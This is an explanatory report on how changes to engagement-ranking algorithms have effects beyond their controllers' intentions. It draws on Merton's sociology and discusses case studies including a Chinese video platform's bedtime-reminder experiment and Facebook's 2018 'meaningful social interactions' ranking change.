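# Second- and third-order consequences of controlling powerful algorithms

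## What controlling an algorithm means, and why its effects can escape the controller

An algorithm is a set of rules by which a computer turns inputs into an output. Some algorithms serve millions of people at once, such as those that order the posts in a social media feed, choose the next video, set the price of petrol or compose a chatbot's reply. The controller of such an algorithm is the person or organisation able to change what it optimises or how it reaches the public. This is usually a company, and in practice a few teams inside it. A controller can change what millions of people see, pay or read within hours, but it is much harder to foresee how those people will react and how their reactions will affect everyone else, and harder still to control these effects.

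Most public argument about this power concerns social media. eNCA's *Amusing or addictive?* (2026) collects the usual criticisms: endless feeds keep people scrolling for longer than they intended, recommendations draw teenage boys towards misogynist influencers, and outrage earns money because it holds attention. In September 2026 Australia was preparing a law that would make companies let users switch off personalised ranking. Few may want to. In a 2025 survey of more than 6,000 people across six countries, about 20 per cent said they would switch it off. Judging these criticisms requires knowing what the ranking consists of.

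### How a feed ranks posts

*Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), an essay by Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes the large social media feeds as more alike than different. When a user opens the app, the software doesn't have time to examine every post, so a fast, rough step selects a few hundred candidates and a slower step ranks them.

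The social network X, formerly Twitter, released the code of its feed on 20 January 2026, and its owner Elon Musk promised a new release every four weeks, as PPC Land reported in *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). In the documentation of a later release, X (2026) describes two pools of candidates: recent posts from accounts the user follows, and posts from strangers that a similarity search matches to the user's past activity. Filters drop duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked accounts. For each remaining candidate, a machine-learning model estimates the probability of 15 actions. Most are signs of interest, such as liking, replying, reposting, pausing over the post or following its author. Others are signs of dislike, such as muting, blocking or reporting. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

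ranking score = sum over all actions of (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)

Blocks, mutes and reports carry negative weights. After some adjustments, for instance to stop one author from filling the screen, the highest-scoring posts go to the top.

X's documentation contains the formula but not the values of the weights, though Twitter published values in March 2023. According to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics, a like counts as much as half a retweet, a reply as much as 27 retweets, and a reply that the post's author answers as much as 75 retweets. The table applies the first few of these weights to a pleasant photograph (post A) and a provocative opinion (post B), using invented probabilities.

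| Predicted action | Weight | Post A: probability | Post A: points | Post B: probability | Post B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 3% | 0.015 |
| Retweet | 1 | 2% | 0.020 | 1% | 0.010 |
| Reply | 27 | 0.5% | 0.135 | 2% | 0.540 |
| Ranking score | | | 0.205 | | 0.565 |

Post B ranks far above post A, although users are less than a third as likely to like it. If the controller cuts the reply weight from 27 to anything below 3, post A moves to the top. The same edit reorders every feed on the service, and it doesn't require anyone to change either post or have an opinion about photographs or provocations.

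A controller can set a number in an algorithm without knowing how large its effect will be. Twitter's 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. In *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (2023), Narayanan warned that this did not mean two to four times the audience. Scores affect reach through a loop of user reactions and new predictions, so the gain could be smaller than twofold or larger than fourfold, and only Twitter could measure it, by experiment. The effect can also change sharply once an adjustment passes a threshold. Narayanan simulated a network in which users had a fixed probability of resharing what they saw, then lowered the chance that they would see one particular post. A 10 per cent cut hardly changed the post's reach, but a 20 per cent cut shrank it tenfold. This was a toy model, but an engineer who had tested only the smaller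 cut would have badly underestimated the effect of the larger one.

### How the system relearns from its users

People choose the formula's weights by hand, but the probabilities come from a model that engineers train on past behaviour. The model estimates how a user will react to a post from how similar users reacted to similar posts. Narayanan calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, at 20 seconds a video and skipping half of them, leaves a record of more than half a million videos. X reports that it has removed every hand-made feature from its system and now relies on its model to interpret each user's engagement history.

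A ranking algorithm shapes what people click on and is then trained on those clicks, so small differences between posts can compound. Narayanan suggests that if one of a creator's two posts is 10 per cent more engaging than the other, it may end up with a hundred times the reach.

The model's predictions are accurate in aggregate, which is enough to find posts that will please or anger many people. It does not need to predict any one person's behavior well. On most platforms, users engage with less than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and on TikTok with a little over 5%.

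### Proxies and A/B tests

A company may want advertising revenue, contented users, perhaps even a healthier public debate, but it can't measure these each time someone scrolls past a post. It can measure engagement, which is activity such as clicks, comments, shares, time spent and return visits. The company therefore predicts engagement as a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of a goal that is hard to measure.

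A proxy causes trouble when it differs from the goal. Before 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how often people clicked on them. Misleading and sexualised thumbnails spread, and YouTube then switched to predicted watch time. Watch time is also a proxy, because ten minutes spent on an angry video count the same whether the viewer is later glad to have watched it or regrets it.

Companies choose between versions of an algorithm mostly by A/B testing. Engineers give the new version to a randomly chosen group of users and compare them with users of the old one. Because the assignment is random, any difference in the groups' later behaviour is, within statistical error, the effect of the change. Managers compare the groups on a few figures, such as the share of users who open the app on a given day, and launch the version that does better.

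An episode at Facebook in early 2021, which Narayanan recounts, shows how much the choice of metrics matters. Facebook surveyed users and trained a model on their answers to recognise posts that were "bad for the world". Posts with a wide reach were more likely to be classified that way. The first version of the model reduced the visibility of objectionable posts, but users opened the app less often. Facebook had measured both effects and gave more weight to the drop in visits, so it launched a weaker version.

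### First-, second- and third-order consequences

A first-order consequence is the direct change a controller makes and usually measures, such as which posts people see or click on. A second-order consequence is how users, producers, rivals or the algorithm adapt to that change. A third-order consequence is what those adaptations do to institutions, markets or people who took no part in them.

The maker of a navigation app might route drivers off a jammed main road and down a residential street, making the average trip two minutes shorter. This first-order consequence appears on the maker's dashboard. The second-order consequences are that drivers learn the short cut and use it without the app, while the routing software detects the new congestion and sends the next cars down a neighbouring street. The third-order consequences are that families on both streets, many of whom have never opened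 the app, get the noise, and the town council pays for speed bumps. The company's test would not have measured these third-order consequences.

Writers number the orders of consequences differently. Porter (1995), writing on technology assessment, the study of a technology's effects on society, adapted an older example that numbers the consequences of television in sequence to show how it may have helped break down community life. Those numbers count causal steps. This report instead counts by who is involved: the controller, then those who respond, then bystanders. A third-order effect need not be larger or worse than a first-order one.

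### Merton's account of unanticipated consequences

The problem is older than computers. In 1936 the American sociologist Robert K. Merton published *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, which examined why deliberate action so often has results that the actor did not foresee. Merton thought organised action was the most instructive to study, because organisations usually state their purpose and an observer can compare the result with it. He noted that unforeseen consequences are not necessarily undesirable. He also wrote that, strictly, the consequences of an action are only those things that would not have occurred without it, which is also what an A/B test estimates. But he added that concrete results come from "the interplay of the action and the objective situation", and a controller determines only the action.

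Merton identified several reasons people fail to foresee the effects of their actions. The most obvious is ignorance. Similar acts can have different outcomes in social life, and forecasting takes time away from acting, so some ignorance is sensible. People can also make errors when they assess a situation, choose a course of action or carry it out. They often assume that what worked before will work again. A team that runs a feed makes this error when it expects the result of a two-week test to hold after publishers have changed what they publish to suit the new score.

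Merton used the phrase "imperious immediacy of interest" for a want so pressing that the actor considers only the immediate result, even though he might have foreseen others. Basic values can have the same effect when people act on a principle without weighing the consequences. Merton's example was the Protestant ethic. Believers worked hard and consumed little out of duty, but this made them rich, which undermined the austerity they had set out to practise. Narayanan describes something loosely similar among Facebook's engineers. In his reading, they believe that ranking should be neutral between kinds of content, and that data will show what users want better than any designer could. Engineers who follow these principles don't need a view of which posts should spread, and they have few ways to correct the ranking when the wrong ones do.

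The last source is the self-defeating prediction, a public forecast that changes the behaviour it concerns. Karl Marx predicted that wealth would concentrate and workers' misery would grow. According to Merton, the spread of that doctrine helped workers to organise, and their organisations slowed the development Marx had predicted. A ranked feed relies on constant forecasting, and the people whose posts it ranks have good reason to study how it works. Once publishers learn that replies raise a post's score, they write posts to provoke replies, so a reply no longer indicates what it did when the engineers chose to count it.

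### The argument in premises

Put together, the mechanics of ranking and Merton's account support an argument that the power of a controller can exceed the controller's intentions:

1. The controller optimises a proxy, because the real goal yields no measurement at the moment of decision.
2. One change to the algorithm reaches millions of people at once.
3. The people and businesses it reaches adapt, and the system relearns from their new behaviour.
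4. The tests that decide a launch are short and record few outcomes.
5. Therefore the controller's influence extends beyond what the controller intended or knew.

Controllers use proxies and reach millions of people at once, as is plain from the way feeds work. This scale multiplies effects and also makes errors uniform. One ranking formula errs in the same direction for everybody, whereas a thousand newspaper editors who misjudge their readers will err in different directions.

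Narayanan offers evidence for the claims about both adaptation and testing. Because reach is unpredictable, commercial creators publish more posts, even at lower quality, so that a few will spread widely each month. American politicians became less civil on Twitter because uncivil posts drew more attention. A platform makes so many changes in six months that it can run a test of that length for only a few of them. In one long test, Facebook found that extra notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. Harm to a whole society affects both the test group and the comparison group, so comparing them may not reveal it.

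The conclusion concerns only influence, meaning the difference a controller's choices make, whether or not anyone steers the result. Researchers have since tried to model influence formally. Engineers can have a great deal of influence and still, in Narayanan's judgement, have very little control over the effects of their recommendation algorithms. The premises don't imply that those effects are large or harmful, and if people hardly adapt, the conclusion is true but unimportant.

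The premises also don't make the controller innocent. Some effects surprise everyone, but others were predicted by staff, or known to managers who left them in place. Parvin and Pollock (2020), in *Unintended by Design*, object to the phrase "unintended consequences" because listeners take "unintended" to mean "unforeseen", which lets the speaker escape responsibility for harms that anyone could have predicted. In their illustration, a scholar questions an enthusiast for centrally controlled city traffic about mass surveillance, hacking and the long waits at the hospitals that the ambulances are speeding to. The enthusiast ends the discussion by replying that there are always unintended consequences. On this view, saying that effects "escape" a controller may just be a polite way to describe negligence.

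Other critics doubt that algorithms have caused the harms attributed to them. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024), in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, reviewed behavioural research and concluded that the average user sees little false or inflammatory content. Most exposure is concentrated in a small fringe of people who strongly want to find it. Around the 2016 US presidential election, 1 per cent of Twitter users accounted for 80 per cent of exposures to links from dubious websites. In their interpretation, users' own demand matters more than recommendations, which on average lead people towards more moderate material. They confine the claim to misinformation and extremist content, leave aside mental health and social trust, and warn that research outside the United States and Western Europe is scant. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) also treats exposure to misleading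 content as relatively rare. Whether algorithms contribute to political polarisation is less settled. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) lists plausible mechanisms, including the anger that engagement ranking can encourage, but describes the exact role of algorithms as still unknown. A controller may thus have known more than it admits or done less than its critics believe, and the answer may differ between a video app and a petrol station.

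## The sleep reminder that increased late-night use of a video app

Many video apps remind people to stop watching, usually with little effect. TikTok tested a prompt that told teenagers when they had spent 60 minutes on the app that day. Their average use fell only from about 108.5 to 107 minutes a day, according to internal documents described in *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024). The documents became public through a lawsuit by the state of Kentucky, and TikTok says the complaint quotes them misleadingly. The complaint also alleges that TikTok planned to "revisit the design" if the prompt cut teenagers' use by more than 10 per cent, according to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the European Commission called TikTok's time-management tools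 too easy to dismiss and asked for effective "screen time breaks", including at night.

In a randomised experiment on a Chinese short-video platform, videos telling people to go to bed raised use between 1 and 5 a.m. by 14.75 per cent. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), who analysed the experiment in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, argue that the reminders gave the recommendation algorithm new data about users' tastes, which made the feed more engaging. The evidence for the rise is much stronger than for this explanation.

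### The campaign

The platform, which the researchers do not name, has more than 400 million daily users. A typical user receives about 400 videos a day, watches 120 of them for at least five seconds and spends roughly 1.8 hours on the app. The company earns money from advertising, gifts to live-streamers and sales of goods, so it gains when people stay longer.

The company recruited 28 celebrities for the campaign, including actors, singers, comedians and a pianist, whose followings ranged from about 100,000 to more than 10 million. They recorded videos, most under thirty seconds long, telling viewers in a friendly tone that it was late and time to sleep. The company publicly presented the campaign as social responsibility, but also used it to study how a small change in ranking affects users and the algorithm.

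The experiment ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022. The platform randomly assigned 10 per cent of its registered users to the treatment and kept the other 90 per cent as controls. The researchers then drew a random sample of 100,000 people from each group, all of whom had used the app on the first day. Controls kept the ordinary ranking score, which depends on the user, the video and the context, such as the time of day. Treated users got one extra term:

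ranking score = f(user, video, context) + b × R

R equals 1 if the video is a sleep reminder, the time is between 1 and 5 a.m., and the treated user has not yet received a reminder. Otherwise R equals 0. The boost b is a positive constant whose size the platform kept secret.

The boost made a reminder more likely to appear but did not guarantee it. If a video needed a score of 0.60 to enter the feed and b were 0.15, a reminder that scored 0.50 before the boost would get in and one that scored 0.40 would not. The boost ended for each treated user once a reminder appeared in their feed, so they received at most one boosted video among the roughly 3,200 videos the feed served over eight days.

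### How use changed

During the campaign, treated users spent 14.75 per cent more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. than controls, and 2.18 per cent more time overall. For someone who spends 1.8 hours a day on the app, the overall rise is about two and a half minutes a day. Time spent on live broadcasts, which the boosted feed doesn't rank, did not change.

The two groups had used the app almost equally in the week before. The boost could not have reached the 68,520 people in the sample who never opened the app at night during the campaign. The researchers also compared treated users and controls among these people and found that they spent the same amount of time on the app, within statistical error.

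Luo and colleagues followed both groups for eight more weeks. The table gives the difference between treated users and controls in selected weeks. The campaign-week figures differ slightly from those above because this analysis uses weekly rather than daily data.

| Week | Late-night use | Total use |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign week | +13.82% | +2.07% |
| 1 week later | +6.93% | +0.86% |
| 2 weeks later | +6.14% | +0.80% |
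| 4 weeks later | +4.95% | +0.94% |
| 6 weeks later | +4.80% | +0.85% |
| 8 weeks later | +3.60% | no clear difference |

The late-night effect halved when the campaign ended and then faded slowly. The lasting effect on total use is less certain, because in three of the six weeks after the campaign it is statistically significant only at the lenient 10 per cent level.

The reminder may have worked as intended on some people. About a third of the sample had not opened the app at night in the week before the campaign. Among these users, the treatment group spent 2.4 per cent less time on the app at night than the control group. This result is also statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level.

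### How a reminder could retrain the feed

Suppose someone likes celebrity videos more than the platform's model estimates. The feed shows few of them, so the model gets few reactions that could correct its estimate. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a Google study of another short-video service, proposes exploration as a remedy, which means recommending videos whose appeal is uncertain in order to learn from the reactions.

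Luo and colleagues describe a second obstacle. Changing a recommendation policy takes effort and computing time, so a platform may leave it alone when the new evidence is weak. They use the term "inaction zone" for the range of evidence too weak to prompt a change.

In their account, the reminder forces exploration because the boost puts a celebrity video in the feed of someone who would rarely have received one. If the person watches to the end, that reaction is added to the training data, and the next update raises the estimate of how much they like such videos. The feed then offers more celebrity videos and more of what celebrity fans tend to watch, so the person stays longer even though the boost has ended. The advice to go to sleep doesn't affect the update, which depends on whether the person watched.

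The researchers put this into a small mathematical model. Let θ be a user's true taste for celebrity content, on a scale from 0 to 1, m the platform's estimate of it and λ the share of such content in the feed. At first the platform sets λ equal to m. The quality of the match between feed and user is

match = 1 − (θ − λ)²

New data move the estimate part of the way towards the truth:

new m = (1 − ω) × old m + ω × θ

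The weight ω lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the data are more informative. The platform changes the feed only if the estimate moves by more than a threshold.

If the true taste is 0.9 and the estimate is 0.5, the match is 0.84. With a threshold of 0.1 for changing the feed, routine data with a weight of 0.05 raise the estimate to 0.52 and leave the feed as it is. Campaign data with a weight of 0.5 raise the estimate to 0.70, which is enough to change the feed and improve the match to 0.96. These weights and the threshold are invented, and the researchers do not claim that their own threshold corresponds to anything an engineer could look up.

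Separate evidence suggests that algorithms can learn from a boost in one place and change what they recommend elsewhere. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) examines an experiment in which a large recommendation system boosted recently published items in some countries but not others. People in the untreated countries also turned to newer items, and the shift was larger where their earlier viewing overlapped more with that of the treated countries. Shared training data probably caused this. The evidence is a correlation between countries, so it is weaker than the experiment's random assignment might suggest.

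### The effect per exposed user

Most treated users never received a reminder. Only 18.48 per cent did, along with 2.26 per cent of controls, for whom a reminder occasionally ranked high enough without help. The treatment therefore changed exposure for 16.22 per cent of people. If it affected nobody else, the whole increase in late-night use must come from this group:

14.75% ÷ 0.1622 ≈ 91%

The researchers themselves estimate that one video of less than half a minute, asking viewers to go to bed, increased their late-night use by 92.85 per cent. They used a standard statistical method that amounts to the same division, with a slightly lower baseline. They estimate that total use rose by 13.51 per cent, or about 15 minutes a day for someone with typical habits.

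The choice of baseline inflates the percentage. The 92.85 per cent figure compares the extra time with average late-night use across the whole sample, including the third who never opened the app at night and so could not have received a boosted reminder. Compared with the average for people who did use the app at night, the same extra time is an increase of about 60 per cent. The proper figure is probably lower still, because heavy night users had more opportunities to receive a reminder. But the number of extra minutes is the same whichever baseline is used, and the average includes nights before the reminder arrived, when it could have had no effect.

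Even 60 per cent is a surprisingly large response to one video. According to Su and colleagues, engagement often stays flat or falls in ordinary A/B tests of exploration. *Online Matching* (2023) describes a test that reserved one place in the feed for exploring fresh videos, and overall engagement fell by 0.05 per cent. Luo and colleagues also call their effect unusually large for such a small change to the feed.

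The difference in late-night use is 15 times its standard error, with one weekly observation per person, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The assumption that the treatment acted only through the reminders people received is weaker. The check on people who stayed off the app at night does not test this assumption for treated users who were on the app at night but received no reminder. If the campaign changed their feeds in some other way, the same total increase would be spread over many more people and would come to only about 15 per cent per night user. Nothing in the published design suggests such a change, but the researchers did not run the platform's software themselves.

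The timing is also hard to reconcile with the proposed mechanism. In the mathematical model, the algorithm relearns after the campaign, and the rise during the campaign comes from the boosted content itself. Yet one video in 3,200 can hardly improve a feed enough to explain the study's largest effect. Either the algorithm had already relearned within the week, or people reacted to the reminders directly, for instance by looking up more videos of the same celebrity. The platform updates its models in batches, but the researchers do not give the interval between updates.

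### Did the algorithm cause the increase?

Treated users' feeds contained slightly more celebrity content, as expected if the algorithm had learned that they wanted it. Celebrity entertainment made up 2.03 per cent of recommended videos among controls and about 2.06 per cent among treated users, a relative increase of 1.46 per cent. Over the eight weeks after the campaign, the gap shrank to 0.58 per cent. These averages include the many treated users who received no reminder. Dividing by 0.1622 again to adjust for them gives a rise of about 9 per cent per exposed user during the campaign and under 4 per cent afterwards.

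The share of gaming videos rose by 3.85 per cent, and astrology and anime also gained more than celebrity entertainment did. The shares of books, current affairs and cars fell. Luo and colleagues found that a category tended to gain more if it had often appeared in the feeds of celebrity fans before the experiment. They conclude that the algorithm revised its estimate of people's wider tastes.

The mix may have changed simply because people stayed up later. The ranking score depends on the time of day, and a feed at 3 a.m. may contain more games and fewer books than a feed at noon. People who stay up later would then see a different mix over the day, even if the algorithm had learned nothing new about them. The researchers report the mix by day, not by hour, so their figures cannot show whether the algorithm changed its estimate of people's tastes or people only changed their bedtimes.

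The new mix also had a small third-order consequence outside the campaign, for the makers of car videos. Treated users received 1.5 per cent fewer car videos during the campaign and 2.45 per cent fewer over the following eight weeks, although they were watching more videos in total. The study measured only activity on the app, so it did not cover the third-order consequence that matters most, lost sleep and its effects on families and employers.

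Novelty could explain part of the increase. A celebrity who appears at 2 a.m. and tells people to go to bed is unusual, and curiosity may keep them watching for a few nights. That would fit the steep drop after the first week, but it doesn't easily explain why the effect was still visible two months later.

Habit is a more plausible explanation for how long the effect lasted, because someone who stays up late for a week may keep doing so. The researchers object that habit would repeat old viewing patterns instead of changing the mix of what people watched across 38 categories. This objection is weaker if the mix changed because people were watching at a different hour. The result for live broadcasts is harder to reconcile with habit. People who were awake for longer, or more attached to the app, should have watched more of those too, but the data rule out a rise of more than about 1 per cent.

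The reminders may also have worked as advertisements for celebrities. To test this, the researchers separated what the algorithm recommended from how often people watched its recommendations. Recommendations shifted towards the categories that celebrity fans like. The rate of watching rose in almost all categories. It tended to rise more for celebrity content, but the estimate was too imprecise to establish a link. These results favour the algorithm over advertising as the explanation for the increased use, but do not rule advertising out.

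A further test gives only weak support for the mechanism, which predicts the largest change for people who had been receiving a moderate amount of celebrity content, since the platform would already be fairly sure about those who received a lot or very little. When the researchers divided users into five groups, the share of celebrity videos rose most in the second and third. But none of the differences from the first group was statistically significant, so the pattern could easily be noise.

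The comparison between treated users and controls is subject to spillovers, because the same model serves everyone and what it learned from treated users may have changed the controls' feeds as well. Luo and colleagues infer that the true effect is, if anything, larger than their estimate. That is reasonable if the controls' feeds shifted in the same direction as the treated users' feeds, but the model of Brennan and colleagues shows that spillovers can inflate a difference as well as shrink it. Li, Wang and Wang (2025) prove in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* that shared data can make the worse of two algorithms look like the better one. The error here is probably small, because only a tenth of users were in the treatment group and each received at most one boosted video.

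The researchers inferred the relearning from logs of what people received and watched, but did not observe the model being updated. The platform could test the mechanism directly by training two copies of the model, one with the reactions to the reminders and one without, and comparing the feeds they produce. It could also freeze the model for half of the users who receive reminders. If late-night use rose as much and for as long in that half as in the other, relearning would not be the cause.

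The study doesn't suggest that anyone at the platform predicted the increase, so the effect looks unforeseen. TikTok, by contrast, had measured the weak effect of its own prompt. A company that repeats the experiment will find it harder to claim that it didn't expect the increase. Luo and colleagues suggest that platforms could use such campaigns deliberately to discover tastes their algorithms have missed, but acknowledge that this conflicts with the aim of getting people to bed.

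## Facebook's 2018 change to its news feed

In January 2018 Facebook changed how it ranks posts in its News Feed, where users spend most of their time on the service. The new ranking favoured posts that made people interact with one another, and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, presented it as good for users' well-being. Within about a year, company researchers reported that publishers and political parties had turned to angrier posts to suit the new ranking. Employees described the problem in writing and proposed remedies, but managers turned several of them down. The Chinese video platform, by contrast, seems not to have expected the effect of its bedtime reminders.

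The public knows this mainly through Frances Haugen, a former product manager who gave internal documents to US regulators and Congress in 2021. Most of the documents are posts and comments from the company's internal network. In Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, a former member of Facebook's integrity staff, which works to reduce harmful content, warns that anyone at the company could post there about any topic, often knowing little about it. Many who joined the debates had no part in the decisions. Memos that report measurements therefore deserve more weight than alarmed comments.

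### The fall in engagement

People had been writing fewer posts of their own on Facebook for years, and comments, likes and reshares fell through 2017. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation by Hagey and Horwitz, quotes a data scientist who wrote in 2020 that the teams studying the decline "never really figured out why" it happened. The teams' best guess was that video and other professional content was part of the problem. The company feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook altogether.

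In November 2017 the News Feed team adopted "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, as its goal. Zuckerberg announced the change in January. He cited research finding that passive viewing did less for well-being than contact with other people, and predicted that time spent on Facebook and some measures of engagement would fall.

The company said less in public about its commercial motive. In an internal training video, an employee spoke of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, and added that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. A company can sincerely hold both motives, but they require different measurements. To improve well-being, it has to find out whether comments leave people better off, whereas to stop comments from declining, it only has to count them.

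### How the points worked

Staff had little more than a month to decide how much each kind of interaction should count. In *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz describes an internal note from December 2017 explaining their method. Staff surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also used experiments that gave some posts a few extra likes or comments to predict how much more people would post after receiving such feedback. The weights therefore partly reflected how much each kind of response encouraged people to keep posting.

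Jenna Burrell, research director at the nonprofit Data & Society, told Metz that this research looked limited because the note does not mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. Facebook replied that a significant amount of research had gone into the metric and that it had tested three versions on some users before the launch.

In the first half of 2018, a like was worth 1 point. An emoji reaction, such as "love", "sad" or "angry", or a reshare without added text was worth 5. A comment or a reshare with added text was worth 30 if the text had at least about five different words. Many people in the surveys had placed little value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as an exchange between the sharer and the sharer's friends.

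Suppose 1,000 people see a wedding photograph and another 1,000 see a post calling the mayor a thief. The table shows scores for invented responses to each.

| Action | Points each | Wedding: number | Wedding: points | Mayor: number | Mayor: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 100 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 20 | 100 | 40 | 200 |
| Reshare without text | 5 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
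| Longer comment | 30 | 5 | 150 | 30 | 900 |
| Total | | | 360 | | 1,170 |

The post about the mayor scores more than three times as high as the wedding post, even though it has a fifth as many likes. Most of its points come from comments. A five-word insult counts as much as a five-word congratulation, and people who are arguing tend to write more than people who are pleased.

Facebook also multiplied the points by a number that reflected how close the people were. The multiplier was 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. If everyone who responded to the post about the mayor was a stranger to its author, its total would fall to 351. That is just below the wedding's 360, assuming the wedding guests were friends and counted in full. The lower multipliers could have protected users from quarrels among strangers, but friends can also argue under a reshare of the post, and their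 comments presumably counted as interactions between friends.

Another part of the algorithm, which staff called "downstream MSI", raised a post in a user's feed if the software predicted that people further down the chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. A post could therefore rank high for someone who was unlikely to respond to it.

### What changed in the feed

The change worked by the measures Facebook cared about most. In tests in August 2018, time spent on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments declined more slowly and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. According to an internal note from November 2019, the metric increased the time people spent looking at their feeds over 2018. Time on the whole platform and time in the feed are different measures, so the two findings may not conflict.

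The results were worse in some places than in others. By April 2018 Facebook had found that the MSI metric was reducing daily use among Android phone owners in India. By the end of September it had identified 11 countries where it combined MSI with more video.

Users found posts from close contacts more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances, according to one memo. But when data scientists surveyed them repeatedly in the summer of 2018, many felt the quality of their feeds had fallen.

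Several internal findings suggest that the new ranking favoured contentious posts. Facebook's researchers wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshares. In 2019 its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on low-quality political news and health misinformation (Merrill and Oremus, 2021, *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, Washington Post). Together with the ranking's weights, these correlations imply that harmful posts had an advantage, but they do not establish how many more of them people saw than in 2017.

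Experiments provide better evidence for part of the effect. When Facebook reduced the downstream boost for political and health posts in early tests, less false content spread. The company says the 2018 change reduced the amount of public content, including posts from political parties. Users may therefore have seen fewer but angrier political posts.

### How publishers and parties adapted

In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain. A BuzzFeed list of phrases that white people supposedly cannot help using had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people who criticised BuzzFeed for writing it or argued with each other about race, while BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles on animals and self-care had trouble spreading. Peretti wrote that junk science, disturbing news and gross images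 also did well, and that his staff felt pressure "to make bad content or underperform".

BuzzFeed had reason to complain whatever the merits of the change, because its traffic fell by 13 per cent in the first half of 2018 compared with the previous six months. Other publishers lost more, with traffic falling by 46 per cent at the right-wing news site Breitbart and by 53 per cent at Topix, a site known for local forums. Facebook had anticipated losses and warned publishers to expect them.

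That November a Facebook researcher looked into the complaint and found that posts linking to BuzzFeed and 13 other popular publishers and sites received more clicks when they had more negative comments. A shocking story may attract both clicks and angry comments, so the comments may not have caused the clicks. The researcher predicted that some publishers would exploit the pattern at the expense of their audience's well-being. Most of the evidence that publishers and parties were already adapting came from the publishers and parties themselves.

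In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported on their meetings with political parties in the European Union. The social media team of one Polish party estimated that the new algorithm had caused the share of its posts that were negative to rise from 50 to 80 per cent. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents brought the most engagement. They told the researchers that they tried to avoid such attacks but eventually used them because they worked. Facebook heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India.

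Parties in several countries gave the same account, which makes it more credible. But politicians who campaign negatively have an interest in blaming an algorithm, and the Polish figures are one team's estimate of its own behaviour.

An outside analysis for the Washington Post, reported in Stars and Stripes (2021), supports only part of the Polish account. It is better evidence that different kinds of posts began to do well than that the parties changed what they posted in response. Sotrender, a social media analytics firm, examined the public posts of Poland's main parties. Before 2018, both positive and negative posts did well, but afterward negative posts were more likely to be shared widely. However, the opposition party Civic Platform had already become more negative in 2015, when it lost elections, and the governing Law and Justice party became more positive on its main page after 2018.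 Sotrender looked only at official pages, and its founder, Dominik Batorski, noted that much of the fighting took place elsewhere.

Figures from Spain are even harder to interpret. Constella Intelligence, a digital risk company, found that insults and threats on public Facebook pages about social and political debate rose by 43 per cent in 15 months. That period began with the clashes over Catalan separatism in autumn 2017, which could explain the whole increase.

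Spanish parties also told Facebook that they felt trapped in a cycle of negative campaigning. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, offer a mathematical model that helps explain how such a trap could arise. Two producers compete to rank first for one user. Each can spend effort on provoking likes, comments or other actions, and the cost rises with the square of the effort. At equilibrium, the point where neither producer would gain by changing its effort alone, each chooses

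effort put into an action = k × weight of the action ÷ cost factor of the action

The cost factor is higher for actions that are harder to provoke. k is the same for every action and both producers. For a given amount of error in the platform's predictions, k is larger when the two producers' expected scores are closer. If likes and long comments have the same cost factor but weights of 1 and 30, each producer puts 30 times as much effort into comments. Because both do so, neither improves its chance of ranking first. Both still spend the extra effort, because either would fall behind if it stopped alone.

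Each post has a fixed value to the reader in this model, so the model leaves out the parties' main concern, that trying to provoke comments made their posts worse.

### Shares of local party posts in the United States

Three political scientists, Kevin Reuning, Anne Whitesell and Lee Hannah, compared responses to the pages of local US parties from January 2016 to August 2021. In an interview with Kissell (2022), in *New research shows Facebook algorithm change may have helped boost visibility*, they gave these totals for shares on Facebook:

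| Local parties | January–June 2018 | January–June 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 222,297 | 800,659 |
| Republican | 150,862 | 1,684,586 |

Shares of Democratic posts rose to 3.6 times their earlier number and shares of Republican posts to 11 times, although Democratic parties posted more often. Using a statistical model, the researchers dated the change to autumn 2018. They found no such jump on Twitter, according to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*. This makes a general rise in Republican enthusiasm a less likely explanation, since it should have increased shares on both services.

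Facebook launched MSI in January 2018, but Democrats were ahead throughout the first half of that year, which complicates the claim that the metric was responsible. A later adjustment to the algorithm could explain the delay, as could the time parties needed to learn what worked. But the break also coincided with the campaign for the November midterm elections. Reuning said the researchers could not identify the cause without access to the algorithm. Meta, Facebook's parent company, called the suggested link "implausible" and pointed to the divisive election cycle. The share counts also do not show whether Republican posts had become angrier.

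In June 2018 Republican leaders went to Facebook to complain about its algorithm changes. Brad Parscale, who had run Donald Trump's digital campaign in 2016, believed that talk of a healthier platform was a cover for reducing the spread of conservative videos. If the 2018 change did help local Republican parties, it did so while Republican leaders thought their side was losing out.

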